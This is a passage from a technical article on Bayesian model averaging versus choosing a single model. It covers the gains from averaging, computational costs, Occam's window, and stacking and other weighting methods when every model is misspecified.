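Weights based on recent accuracy can improve the hubs' averages. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* compares weighted with unweighted ensembles for influenza. In 2023–24, the best weighted ensemble for national admissions, a median with weights from the previous six weeks, improved on the unweighted ensemble's score by 9 per cent. For states and territories, the best improvement was 6 per cent. But a median with weights from only the previous two weeks did not beat the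 unweighted national ensemble. These weights measure recent forecasting performance, so the results provide little evidence about posterior probabilities.

### When does averaging help?

*Model Selection and Averaging* (Cui and Yang, 2026) gives theoretical results on how much the best possible average of nested regressions improves on the best possible single one. The forecaster adds variables in a fixed order. For each variable, θ² measures how much the part that the earlier variables don't predict contributes to the outcome. The variance from estimating that part's effect, v, equals the noise variance divided by the number of observations.

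Including a variable adds v to the squared error, and leaving it out adds θ². When the most useful variables come first, the best single model can include those with θ² greater than v and omit the rest, so each variable adds the smaller of θ² and v to its error.

An average can include the variable partially. If the models that contain it have a total weight of γ, the error is

(1 − γ)²θ² + γ²v

The first part is the error from shrinking a real effect, and the second is the estimation error that remains. The sum is smallest when γ = θ²/(θ² + v), which gives an error of θ²v/(θ² + v). With v set to 1, the results are:

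| Strength of effect, θ² | Best single model's error | Best average's error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 1% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.800 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1% |

Averaging reduces error most when a variable's effect is about as large as the noise in its estimate, because whether to include the variable is then a close call. It reduces error only a little for variables that clearly matter or clearly don't, and never by more than half.

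The overall gain from averaging depends on how much of the single model's error comes from these borderline variables. With ten strong variables and ten borderline ones, each adding about 1 to the single model's error, averaging reduces the total from 20 to 15, or by 25 per cent. Cui and Yang prove that, as the data grow, the gain remains substantial only if borderline variables still account for a substantial share of the error. The number of borderline variables doesn't determine the gain by itself, because a very large number of weak variables can account for nearly all of the error.

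Peng and Yang, whose earlier work Cui and Yang generalise, showed that the advantage of averaging depends on how quickly the effects shrink along the sequence. When they shrink slowly, there are always many borderline variables. If the squared effects are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and v is 0.0001, the best average has an error about 21 per cent lower than the best single model's, and more data would not reduce this advantage. If each squared effect is a tenth of the one before, only a few variables are ever borderline. The advantage is then 12 per cent with the same v and falls to 7 per cent with 10,000 times as much data.

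In practice nobody knows the right order for the variables in advance. If a weak variable comes before a strong one, no set of weights can include the strong one more fully than the weak one. Cui and Yang show that the best average then treats some neighbouring variables as a block. They also show that the gain from averaging depends on how much of the single model's error comes from blocks whose average strength is close to the noise level.

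These results describe an ideal forecaster who knows the true effects and can find both the best model and the best weights. A real forecaster has to estimate the weights, which reduces the gain from averaging, but also has to choose the single model from noisy data. The ideal weights are not posterior probabilities, so these results don't directly cover Bayesian model averaging. Le and Clarke have a result that does, along with stacking and other methods. As Cui and Yang summarise it, under certain conditions and with enough data, these averages predict at least as well, by squared error, as any model in them. The result doesn't establish how large any improvement is.

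Cui and Yang also provide a way to estimate the possible gain from averaging from the data, with a confidence interval. A simpler sign is the number of models that are nearly as good as the best, since they prove that the gain must be large when this number is large relative to the best model's total error. Their method assumes that the errors are independent and have the same variance, so it would need adapting for most economic series. Where it applies, a forecaster can use it to check whether averaging could improve much on one model before deciding whether to give the user that model or the average.

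## What does each choice cost to compute?

Using a single model instead of an average of many can save computation on every forecast, but obtaining the model weights and choosing the model also take computation. Once the weights are known, it takes little work to find either the most probable model or the one closest to the mixture on a short list. On a list of billions, finding even the most probable model requires a search that may miss it.

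### Obtaining the weights

Every rule requires computing the weights first. Given ten weights, the forecaster finds the most probable model in one pass through the list, which takes nine comparisons.

The list of models can be very long. With p optional variables there are 2ᵖ regressions, so each extra variable doubles the work, and 30 variables give more than a billion models. García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito calculated every posterior probability in a problem with 35 variables and 178 measurements of ozone in California (*Inferences in Bayesian variable selection problems with large model spaces*, 2011). The 34 billion regressions took 150 processors about 20 hours, or a third of a millisecond of processor time per regression. A version with 65 variables would take a million processors more than 350 years. With 100 variables there are 1.26 × 10³⁰ models (*Model Averaging and its Use in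 Economics*, 2017), and geneticists may have tens of thousands of variables.

The ozone calculation was fast for each model because the researchers used a g-prior, which gives the marginal likelihood by a formula. For a regression with k variables and N observations, the marginal likelihood divided by that of a regression with no variables is

B = (1 + g)^((N − k − 1)/2) / (1 + g × SSE/SSE₀)^((N − 1)/2)

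Here SSE and SSE₀ are the sums of squared errors of the two regressions, so the forecaster needs only one new number for each model. Many other models have no such formula. *Reversible Jump MCMC With No Regrets* (2026) describes methods that estimate the posterior probabilities by simulating models and parameter values together, without calculating any marginal likelihoods.

### Searching by simulation

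Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the list of models instead of evaluating every one. In the version that García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito used, the computer goes through the variables one at a time. For each, it compares the current regression with and without that variable and picks one at random, in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If the regression with the variable is three times as probable, the computer includes the variable 75 per cent of the time. In the long run, the walk visits every model in proportion to its posterior probability.

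The share of visits is therefore an estimate of a model's probability. If the true probability is q and the n visits are independent, the standard error is

√(q(1 − q)/n)

In the ozone problem, the modal model has a probability of 0.0009. In 10,000 visits the walk reaches that model only about nine times, so the standard error of the estimated probability is 0.0003, a third of the probability. Reducing the error to 1 per cent of the probability would take about 11 million visits. A variable with an inclusion probability of one half appears in about 5,000 of the 10,000 visits, so the standard error of its estimated inclusion probability is 0.005, or 1 per cent of that probability. These standard errors assume independent visits. Successive visits are not independent, but the estimated inclusion probabilities varied across ten repeated runs by roughly as much as the formula predicts.

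Barbieri and Berger see a practical advantage in the median probability model because the forecaster only has to decide whether each of p inclusion probabilities is above one half, which is often much easier than estimating 2ᵖ model probabilities. The decision is hard only for a variable whose inclusion probability is close to one half. In the ozone problem with 65 variables, nine of ten runs gave the same median model, and the tenth differed by one variable, whose estimated inclusion probability was 0.497 with a standard error of 0.002.

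The forecaster can find the modal model even when the estimates of individual probabilities are poor. The computer calculates the prior probability times the marginal likelihood for every model the walk visits, and the model with the largest product is the most probable of them. The walk therefore needs to reach the modal model only once. If that model has a probability of 0.0009, the chance of missing it in 10,000 independent visits is about one in 8,000, and all ten runs found it.

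A search is more likely to miss the most probable model when the probability is spread over more models. With 65 variables, García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito made ten runs of 100,000 model visits with each of three methods. The best model found in any run turned up in only three, four and one of the ten runs, respectively, and nobody knows whether a better one exists.

The two other methods search for good models instead of sampling them in proportion to their probability. They then set the probability of every unvisited model to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. *A subsampling approach for Bayesian model selection* (2022) attributes this renormalised estimate to Clyde and others. The estimate uses the exact marginal likelihoods, but it can be badly biased if the search misses most of the probability. In the smaller ozone problem, the 1,000 most probable models together have only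 7 per cent of the probability. One variable had a true inclusion probability of 0.56. The visit counts gave 0.56, while the two renormalised methods gave 0.93 and 0.08. In each of the ten runs, only the visit counts gave the correct median model.

That result concerns inclusion probabilities. *Bayesian Variable Selection on Model Spaces Constrained by Heredity Conditions* (2013) warns that estimating the probabilities of individual models from visit counts may take an impractical number of iterations. A forecaster can reasonably use the counts to estimate the variables' inclusion probabilities and the exact products to compare models.

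### Finding the closest member

The closest member has the highest expected log score under the mixture, and a forecaster can estimate that score by simulation:

1. Draw S outcomes from the mixture.
2. Calculate log pₖ(y) for each of the K models at each of the S outcomes.
3. Average the S values for each model, and take the model with the highest average.

This takes K × S evaluations and ranks every candidate. The same table of values also gives the mixture's density at each outcome, p(y) = Σ wₖ pₖ(y), so the forecaster can estimate the divergence itself without evaluating any model again:

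KL(p‖pₖ) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ [log p(yₛ) − log pₖ(yₛ)]

With only a few possible outcomes, simulation is unnecessary. The growth example has three models and three outcomes, so nine logarithms give the exact answer.

When there are too many models to compute a weight for each, the forecaster can use the MCMC walk instead. The walk visits models roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities, so drawing one outcome from the model at each visit gives a sample from the mixture. The forecaster can then score a shortlist of candidate models on that sample.

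Two features of a problem can multiply the number of evaluations. A model's predictive density is often an average over many plausible parameter values. If that average has no formula, computing it once with 1,000 parameter values takes 1,000 evaluations. A regression's forecast also depends on its explanatory variables, so using S draws at each of 200 settings of those variables would take 200 × K × S evaluations. If only the average score matters, the forecaster can divide the draws among the settings, for example using 50 at each for a total of 10,000.

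### How many draws are enough?

The number of draws needed depends on how close the leading candidates' expected log scores are. In the growth example, the difference between the log scores of Models B and A has a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 1.56 under the mixture. With 100 draws, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.16, which is small enough to tell the models apart. If the mean difference were 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.5, it would take (2 × 0.5/0.01)² = 10,000 draws for the mean difference to equal two standard errors. Scoring all the models on the same draws helps when their forecasts are similar, because an unusual sample then affects their scores in similar ways. If two candidates are still too close to tell apart, choosing the wrong one lowers the expected log score very little.

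Rare outcomes are a more serious problem. With Poland and Hutter's two coins, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.0039 after seven tails in a row. A sample of 100 draws has a 68 per cent chance of containing no heads, and the always-tails coin would then appear to be the closest member, although its true divergence is infinite. A large sample would almost certainly include heads, but an outcome with a probability of one in a million could still be absent from 10,000 draws.

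### Formulas for normal mixtures

The KL divergence between two normal distributions has an exact formula, but the divergence between mixtures of them does not, because it involves the logarithm of a sum. If the candidates are single normal distributions, the forecaster can still rank them exactly. The earlier formula for the expected log score works with each candidate's variance σₖ² in place of σ², and −½ log(2πσₖ²) in place of the constant. In the inflation example, the two models' expected scores are −4.62 and −6.22. The forecaster needs the mixture's own expected score only to find out how much accuracy the forecast loses by using the better model instead of the mixture.

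Durrieu, Thiran and Kelly, in *Lower and Upper Bounds for Approximation of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, compare several ways to approximate the full divergence. The variational approximation, which Hershey and Olsen proposed in 2007, uses only divergences between single normals. When a single normal q replaces a mixture of models a, b and so on, it simplifies to

Σₐ wₐ KL(pₐ‖q) + Σₐ wₐ log Σ_b w_b e^(−KL(pₐ‖p_b))

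The part before the plus sign is the average loss over the models that might be true. The other part doesn't depend on q, so this approximation also ranks single normal candidates correctly. Another approximation uses the areas under the products of pairs of densities. Durrieu and colleagues combine pieces of the two approximations to derive a lower and an upper bound, and they propose the midpoint of the bounds as another approximation.

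These are the results when the first inflation model, with a mean of 2 per cent, replaces the mixture:

| Method | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Exact value | 2.59 |
| Variational approximation | 2.53 |
| Product approximation | 0.95 |
| Lower and upper bounds | 0.77 to 2.70 |
| Midpoint of the bounds | 1.74 |

The variational approximation does best here. In tests on 100 artificial mixtures, Durrieu and colleagues found that it tended to be somewhat too high and the product approximation too low. The midpoint was closer when the divergence was large, but the inflation example shows that it isn't always the better choice. The bounds can also be far apart. For two identical one-dimensional normals, whose divergence is zero, they are −0.15 and 0.15, and with 39 dimensions they are about −6 and 6.

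These formulas are faster than simulation. For two mixtures with K components each, they take work proportional to K², while simulation with S draws takes work proportional to K × S. With 10 components and 10,000 draws, those products are 100 and 100,000. With enough draws, simulation can come as close to the exact value as the forecaster likes, but the estimate from a given sample has no guaranteed accuracy. *Guaranteed bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of univariate mixtures* (2016) gives bounds for one-dimensional mixtures, and in one of its tests an estimate from 1,000 draws could fall outside them.

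### The cost of a refitted projection

Projection replaces these evaluations with optimisations, which are much slower. Projecting draw by draw needs one optimisation for every posterior draw and every smaller model, so 4,000 draws and 30 models need 120,000. Grouping the draws into clusters reduces this to one optimisation per cluster for each model. Piironen and colleagues give an example with 50 observations and 30 variables, in which leave-one-out cross-validation needs 50 × 30 = 1,500 projections. Projecting every draw would take 25 to 50 minutes, while using ten clusters takes 4 to 8 seconds. They add that reusing projections that occur in several rounds would narrow the gap.

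The forecaster also has to find the smaller models. With p variables, forward search, which adds the best remaining one at each step, considers

p(p + 1)/2 + 1

models, or 211 for 20 variables. McLatchie and colleagues recommend about 20 clusters for this search, 400 draws for measuring the accuracy of the models it finds, and all the draws for the final model.

Repeating the search within cross-validation multiplies the computing time again. If a projection with 20 clusters takes t seconds, ten rounds of searching take 10 × [p(p + 1)/2 + 1] × t. Measuring accuracy with 400 draws takes 20 times as long per model but is done only for the p + 1 models on the path, so it adds 10 × (p + 1) × 20 × t. With t = 0.05 and 20 variables, the search takes under 2 minutes and the measurement 3.5 minutes. With 100 variables, the search takes 42 minutes and the measurement 17. These times exclude refitting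 the reference model in each round.

Piironen and colleagues avoid the refitting by reweighting the draws they already have. To imitate leaving out observation i, they weight each draw in proportion to 1/p(yᵢ | θ), which reduces the influence of parameter values that fit that observation well. They also smooth the largest weights, since a few draws could otherwise dominate. In an example with 50 variables and 50 observations, the whole validation took a few seconds, while fitting the reference model once took about half a minute. They use a diagnostic to check whether the approximation is reliable.

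A faster search penalises the total size of the coefficients and ranks the variables by the order in which they enter as the penalty falls. Piironen and colleagues used it on five medical data sets with up to 22,283 variables. These timings, for three of the five, are in seconds and include cross-validation:

| Data set | Variables | Reference model | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | 1,536 | 30.4 | 3.6 |
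| Prostate cancer | 5,966 | 49.4 | 7.6 |
| Glioma | 22,283 | 95.8 | 14.2 |

The reference model accounted for almost 90 per cent of the computing time in all five cases, so anyone who already has a good mixture has done most of the computation. McLatchie and colleagues find that forward search often gives more accurate small models, so with more than about 40 variables they suggest using the faster method to set a maximum model size and then running forward search up to that limit.

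### Shortening the list with Occam's window

Occam's window reduces the computation in every later step by discarding models. The forecaster drops any model whose probability is less than a fraction C of the most probable model's, and may then drop any model that contains a simpler and more probable one. Madigan and Raftery introduced the method in 1994 and used C = 1/20.

In Hald's cement data, the most probable regression has a probability of 0.275, so the cut-off is 0.014. Seven of the 16 regressions pass. The other nine have a combined probability of 0.004, so dropping them changes the mixture's probability of any event by at most 0.004.

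The optional step is far more harmful. It removes {x₁, x₂, x₄} because that regression contains {x₁, x₂}, which is more probable. But {x₁, x₂, x₄} is the regression closest to the average, with an excess loss of 0.18, compared with 1.71 for the best one left. A forecaster looking for the closest member should therefore apply only the probability cut-off.

Even the cut-off can discard most of the mixture when no model stands out. In Ley and Steel's growth regressions, the most probable model has about 1 per cent of the probability, which puts the cut-off near 0.0005. The top 1,606 models together hold half the probability, an average of 0.0003 each, so fewer than 1,606 models pass the cut-off and they hold less than half of the probability. *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling* (2022) defends such losses where people want to interpret the models,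 because many poor models can together keep a large share of the probability until data are plentiful. This justifies the cut-off if the prior gave those models too much probability, but not if they represent real uncertainty.

Onorante and Raftery (2014), in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window*, adapt the method to forecasts updated every period. After each forecast, they add every model that differs by one variable from a model in the window, reweight all the models using the new observation, and apply the cut-off again. This lets a discarded model return if it becomes useful.

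Because the models in the window keep changing, Onorante and Raftery re-estimate each one from the start of the data. With T periods and N models in the window, this takes about N × T(T + 1)/2 estimations, compared with 2ᴶ × T for updating all the regressions on J variables. For 45 quarters and 25 variables, a window of 10,000 models takes 10.4 million estimations instead of 1.5 billion, or about 146 times fewer, which makes averaging practical. When they used the method to estimate current growth in the euro area, averaging over the window had a mean absolute error of 0.33 percentage points, against 0.35 for its most probable model.

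### A budget for ten models

Suppose a forecaster has ten weighted models and 10,000 draws, and that evaluating a density takes a microsecond and an optimisation takes ten milliseconds. The differences in computing time between the tasks are large enough that they would remain even if these speeds were quite different.

| Task | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the modal model | 9 comparisons | Negligible |
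| Find the closest member | 100,000 evaluations | 0.1 seconds |
| The same, averaging each density over 1,000 parameter values | 100 million evaluations | 100 seconds |
| Project every draw onto ten smaller models | 100,000 optimisations | 17 minutes |
| Project 20 clusters onto ten smaller models | 200 optimisations | 2 seconds |

For a list this short, the amount of computation is hardly a reason to prefer the modal model to the closest member. Projection is computationally feasible too, although McLatchie and colleagues think it may be unnecessary with fewer than about ten models, since the forecaster can compare them directly.

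### When does a single model repay its cost?

Let F be the cost of finding the single model once the weights exist. Each forecast costs M with the mixture and m with the single model, and L is the value of the accuracy that the user loses per forecast. The single model repays its cost after

F / (M − m − L)

forecasts, provided that M − m is greater than L. Otherwise it never does.

Suppose each of the ten models costs £2 to run, so the mixture costs £20 and a single model saves £18 per forecast. If finding the single model costs £900 in staff and computer time, the savings cover that cost after 50 forecasts, provided the lost accuracy costs the user nothing. If the lost accuracy costs £12 per forecast, breaking even takes 150 forecasts. If it costs £20, the mixture is cheaper however long the single model would stay in use. Linear regressions average into a single equation, so their mixture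 costs almost the same to run as a single model unless the extra inputs are expensive, and switching may save nothing.

The same reasoning applies to the choice between single models. In the growth example, the modal model's expected log score is 0.53 lower than the closest member's. If a unit of log score is worth £10 to the user, and searching for the closest member costs £90 more than taking the modal model, the search pays for itself by the 18th forecast.

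The break-even point applies only if the forecaster keeps the same model until then. Updating the weights means running every model on the new data, so a forecaster who reselects before each forecast still has to maintain all ten. If the break-even point is 50 forecasts, a daily forecaster has to keep the same model for at least 50 days, and a quarterly forecaster for more than 12 years.

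## What if every model in the set is wrong?

When no model in the set is true, posterior weights usually still concentrate on the model closest to the truth in KL divergence as data accumulate. The mixture, the most probable model and the model closest to the mixture then give the same forecast, so the choice between them no longer matters. But a mixture with different weights may forecast better than any single model in the set. Forecasters can choose weights for that purpose, although the model with the largest weight may forecast poorly on its own.

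### Three cases

Yao and colleagues distinguish three cases, using terms from Bernardo and Smith in which M stands for the model set. In the M-closed case, one of the models is true, though nobody knows which. In the M-complete case, the truth is outside the set but the forecaster can state a belief about it, perhaps as a simulation that is too slow to run every day or too complicated to explain. In the M-open case, the truth is outside the set and the forecaster lacks the time, knowledge or computing power to state such a belief.

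Bayesian model averaging suits the M-closed case, where one of the models in the set is true. In the M-complete case, none of them is true, but the forecaster can state a belief about the truth. The best single model is then the one with the highest expected score under that belief, which is the closest-member rule with the belief in place of the mixture. In the M-open case, the forecaster can't state such a belief and has only the data to use instead. Most economic forecasting is probably M-open.

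Whether a model is true also depends on what information it uses. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an input x is uniform between 0 and 1 and an event happens with probability x. A model that ignores x and always predicts 0.5 is right about how often the event happens overall. A model that gives the event a probability of √x is wrong for every x except 0 and 1, but it has the better expected log score, −0.58 against −0.69.

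### Why posterior weights concentrate

Suppose outcomes follow a distribution g that is not in the set. Each new outcome y multiplies the odds of model j against model k by pⱼ(y)/pₖ(y), so the log odds rise on average by

KL(g‖pₖ) − KL(g‖pⱼ)

per observation. If model j is closer to the truth by only 0.01, its odds after 1,000 observations will typically have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

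In the growth example, suppose the mixture is exactly right, so low, middle and high growth have true probabilities of 0.4775, 0.3195 and 0.2030 every year. Model B is 0.53 closer to these probabilities than Model A, so after 20 years B's odds against A will typically have grown by a factor of nearly 40,000. Updating by Bayes' rule has then moved the forecaster from a perfect forecast to Model B's, which loses 0.082 a year in expected log score, and more data will only make the forecaster more confident in B.

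The posterior weights don't always settle on the model closest to the true distribution. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted regression models that assumed constant noise to simulated data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior favoured worse and worse models with more and more variables.

### Overconfident probabilities

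The weights can also become extreme long before they are reliable. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and two wrong models, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and the other with 0.6. The models start out equally probable. After x heads in n tosses, the odds in favour of the 0.6 model are

(0.6/0.4)^(2x − n)

With 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds between the two models are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, although the data fit a fair coin almost perfectly. One model has more than 99 per cent of the probability unless the number of heads is within five of half the tosses. A fair coin lands in that range in 27 per cent of samples of 1,000 tosses and in fewer than 1 per cent of samples of a million. Outside it, either model is equally likely to be the one favoured. An equal mixture of the two gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5.

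If the tail-biased model gives heads a probability of 0.42 instead, it is closer to the truth than the other model, and its posterior probability must eventually approach 1. But in 14.8 per cent of samples of 1,000 tosses, the worse model has a posterior probability above 0.99. The chance of this stays above 1 per cent until there are more than 11,600 tosses. The problem doesn't arise when both models err in the same direction, as with 0.40 and 0.42.

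Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why biologists often find that an evolutionary tree has a posterior probability close to 100 per cent, even when proteins and the DNA that encodes them lead to different trees.

Economists and neuroscientists have the same problem. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined nine versions of the Smets-Wouters model, a standard model of the American economy. One version had a posterior probability of 0.99. They then made 1,000 artificial data sets by resampling blocks of the original series. In 35 per cent of these, some version had a probability above 0.99, but five different versions reached that level across the data sets. In a study of how the brain processes speech, the data seemed to show with certainty which region the sound signal enters, but some resampled data sets pointed just as firmly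 to another region.

To find the cause, Oelrich and colleagues calculated how much the log of the Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, varies from sample to sample. For two regressions that assume the same known noise variance, its variance is

r D² + ½ r² F

Here r is the true noise variance divided by the assumed one. D² is the sum of squared differences between the models' best possible forecasts, in units of the assumed variance. F measures the flexibility that the models don't share, and is close to 2 if each has one variable unrelated to anything in the other. Overconfidence is therefore most likely when the models forecast very differently, are flexible in different ways and assume too little noise.

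Suppose two regressions are equally far from the truth and each has one such variable. Over 100 observations, their best forecasts typically differ by half a standard deviation of the noise, so D² is 25. If r is 1, the variance is 26, and one model will have a probability above 99 per cent in about 35 per cent of samples. If the true noise variance is twice the assumed one, this happens in about half of samples.

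A long list of overlapping regressions is less prone to the problem, which may help explain why the probability in Ley and Steel's growth regressions was spread so thinly. A short list of very different models is the most dangerous, and a forecaster might draw up such a list to represent a wide range of opinion.

Oelrich and colleagues mention one remedy, Huggins and Miller's method of calculating the posterior on many resampled data sets and averaging the results. With 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, this would give the 0.6 model a probability of about 0.65 instead of 0.99.

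### Inherited faults

A model close to the mixture may still be far from the truth. Suppose the true probabilities of low, middle and high growth are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and the forecaster keeps the original weights.

| | Weight | KL from the mixture | KL from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.610 | 1.705 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.082 | 0.224 |
| Model C | 0.25 | 0.785 | 0.156 |
| Mixture | | 0 | 0.258 |

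Model C is the best forecast available, although it has the smallest weight and is the furthest from the mixture. The closest-member rule selects B. A refitted projection could do worse than B, because a model flexible enough to match the mixture would also reproduce the mixture's main error, a probability of 0.20 for high growth instead of 0.50.

The usual reply is that the forecaster should check the mixture before projecting it, then test the chosen model on held-out data. If growth were high in five of the next ten years, the forecaster would have good reason to doubt the mixture, which gives five or more such years a probability of only 3.5 per cent. Testing the models on new outcomes would soon rule out Model A. By the earlier formula for the number of draws, the average gap between C's score and A's would reach two standard errors after about nine forecasts. Telling C from B would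 take about 900. These checks should therefore reveal large faults, but small ones may go unnoticed for as long as the model is in use.

Posterior probabilities are no help with the check, because they only rank the models against each other. Li and Dunson, in *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities*, propose comparing each model with a flexible reference model f₀ that makes few assumptions about the shape of the truth. With n observations, model k's absolute weight is

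exp[−n KL(f₀‖pₖ)]

Dividing each absolute weight by the sum of all the weights gives relative weights, called D-probabilities. The model with the largest D-probability is the one closest to the reference, so choosing the most probable model and choosing the closest model always give the same result if the reference replaces the mixture. D-probabilities are also much less sensitive to vague priors than posterior probabilities are.

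For 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, a natural reference is a coin with an unknown bias, estimated at about 0.506. The D-probability of the 0.6 model is then 0.99, as extreme as its posterior probability. But its absolute weight is only about one in 70 million, a clear sign that neither model is adequate.

The warning can be too sensitive. A model with a divergence of 0.001 from the reference is good enough for almost any purpose, yet after 10,000 observations its absolute weight is only 0.00005. The forecaster should therefore look at the divergence as well as the weight. The results also depend on the choice of reference. For regressions, Li and Dunson use a Gaussian process, a flexible model of smooth curves.

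### Stacking

Posterior weights concentrate because of what they maximise. They are the weights w that give the highest value of

Σₖ wₖ log p(D | Mₖ) − KL(w‖prior weights)

The sum is a weighted average of the models' separate scores, so it is largest when all the weight is on the model with the highest score. The penalty for moving away from the prior weights limits this concentration at first, but it doesn't grow with the data, while the gaps between the scores usually do.

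Stacking scores the mixture instead. Yao and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and y₋ᵢ is all the data except observation i. Each model thus predicts every observation without having seen it. For a time series, the forecaster can use each model's predictions from earlier data only.

Stacking averages the models' predictions before taking the logarithm, so a model can get weight by predicting well where the others predict badly. With 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, stacking gives the two wrong coins weights of 0.53 and 0.47, and the mixture's probability of heads is 0.506. Wang and colleagues note that weights chosen this way need not go to zero or one, whether or not the models are correct. According to *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016), by Le and Clarke,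 stacking weights are also the best by Bayesian standards in both settings, given enough data.

### Why the largest stacking weight can mislead

The table shows what happens in the growth example after very many years, for each of the two sets of true probabilities used above.

| True probabilities | Kind of weights | A | B | C | Mixture's loss | Modal model | Closest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
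| 0.4775, 0.3195, 0.2030 | Posterior | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.082 | B | B |
| | Stacking | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | A | B |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | Posterior | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.156 | C | C |
| | Stacking | 0.17 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.018 | C | B |

The stacked mixture is better in both cases, but it doesn't reliably identify the best single model. In the upper half of the table, stacking gives the most weight to A, which forecasts much worse than B on its own. In the lower half, the model closest to the stacked mixture is B, which has zero weight and is further from the truth than C. With this much data, posterior weights pick out the model closest to the truth, so they identify the best single model in both cases.

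*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* proves that a model's stacking weight, unlike its posterior probability, is roughly the probability that it will give the actual outcome a higher probability than any other model does. The proof requires that, for most outcomes, one model is clearly ahead of the others. In the upper half of the table, A is ahead when growth is low, B when it is middling and C when it is high, so their probabilities of being ahead are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. These differ somewhat from the exact stacking weights because B is only slightly ahead of C when growth is middling, but using them as weights would lose only 0.007 a year. Model A has the largest weight because low growth is common, even though A does terribly in other years.

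Stacking weights may not be unique. Suppose three wrong models of the fair coin give heads probabilities of 0.40, 0.51 and 0.60. Equal weights on the 0.40 and 0.60 models give a forecast of 0.5, and so do weights of 1/11 on the 0.40 model and 10/11 on the 0.51 model. Stacking rates both sets of weights equally, although the first gives no weight to the 0.51 model, which is by far the best of the three alone.

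In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 250 candidate statistical models of expected annual losses from natural disasters in American counties. They then compared posterior weights with a version of stacking that penalises large departures from the posterior weights.

| Hazard | Largest posterior weight | Largest stacking weights | Held-out score, posterior | Held-out score, stacking |
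|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Model 139: 1.000 | Model 1: 0.759; model 65: 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | Model 24: 1.000 | Model 24: 0.588; model 13: 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | Model 83: 0.998 | Model 138: 0.666; model 83: 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

The top model changed for two of the three hazards, but the accuracy of the mixtures hardly changed. Each comparison used only 20 counties to fit the models and 10 to test them, which is too few to tell which weights are better. The results do show that which model ranks first may have little to do with the quality of the forecast.

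A forecaster who wants to use one model from the set unchanged should compare the models' held-out scores, though this can overfit when there are many models. Stacking is more useful when a model will be refitted to approximate the stacked mixture. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* recommends that users who need a small model stack first, then project the result onto fewer variables.

### Penalising optimism

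Stacking can do badly with little data, because the forecaster has to estimate the weights from a few noisy predictions. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, offers an alternative. It starts with each model's optimism, which is how far its log score on the data used to fit it exceeds its score on new data. Cross-validation can supply an estimate. The starting weights are proportional to e^(−optimism), and the final weights minimise

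Σₖ wₖ log(wₖ / starting weightₖ) − Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ)

The second sum measures how well the mixture fits the data, using models fitted to all of the data. The first sum keeps the weights close to their starting values unless moving them further improves the fit enough.

Suppose a flexible model scores −50 on its own data and −58 in cross-validation, while a simple model scores −53 and −55. Optimism, the gap between the two scores, is 8 for the flexible model and 2 for the simple one, so the starting weights favour the simple model by e⁶, or about 400 to 1. The flexible model can regain some weight if it fits observations that the simple one misses. As the data grow, fit matters more relative to the starting weights.

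In a simulation and on several real data sets, Vassend's method did as well as or better than stacking and posterior-style weights, especially in small samples. If all the weight must go to a single model, the formula selects the one with the best score after subtracting its optimism, which here is the simple model with −55. Vassend proves that, within a broad family of penalties, only this penalty always agrees with ordinary model selection in that situation.

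### Predictively oriented posteriors

The same problem arises within a single model, because an ordinary posterior concentrates on one value of the parameters even if no value is right. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, apply the idea behind stacking to parameters. They choose a distribution Q over the parameter values θ to minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q‖prior)/n

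An ordinary posterior minimises the same expression with the logarithm inside the integral.

Suppose inflation follows the earlier two-humped mixture, with 60 per cent of outcomes centred on 2 per cent and 40 per cent centred on 6. The forecaster's model is a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. With plenty of data, the ordinary posterior settles on a mean of 3.6 per cent, and the forecast again loses 1.31 in expected log score. The predictively oriented posterior keeps about 60 per cent of its weight near 2 and 40 per cent near 6, and loses almost nothing. If the model were right, both posteriors would settle on the true mean. So if the weight stays spread out however much data arrives, that is a sign that the model is wrong.

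These posteriors are harder to compute. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) explains that standard sampling methods don't work because the posteriors' density has no formula that a computer can evaluate at a given point. *Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference* (Javeed, Kouri and colleagues, 2026) turns the problem into one with n + 1 unknowns for n observations, however complicated the parameters are. The method also covers a finite list of models.

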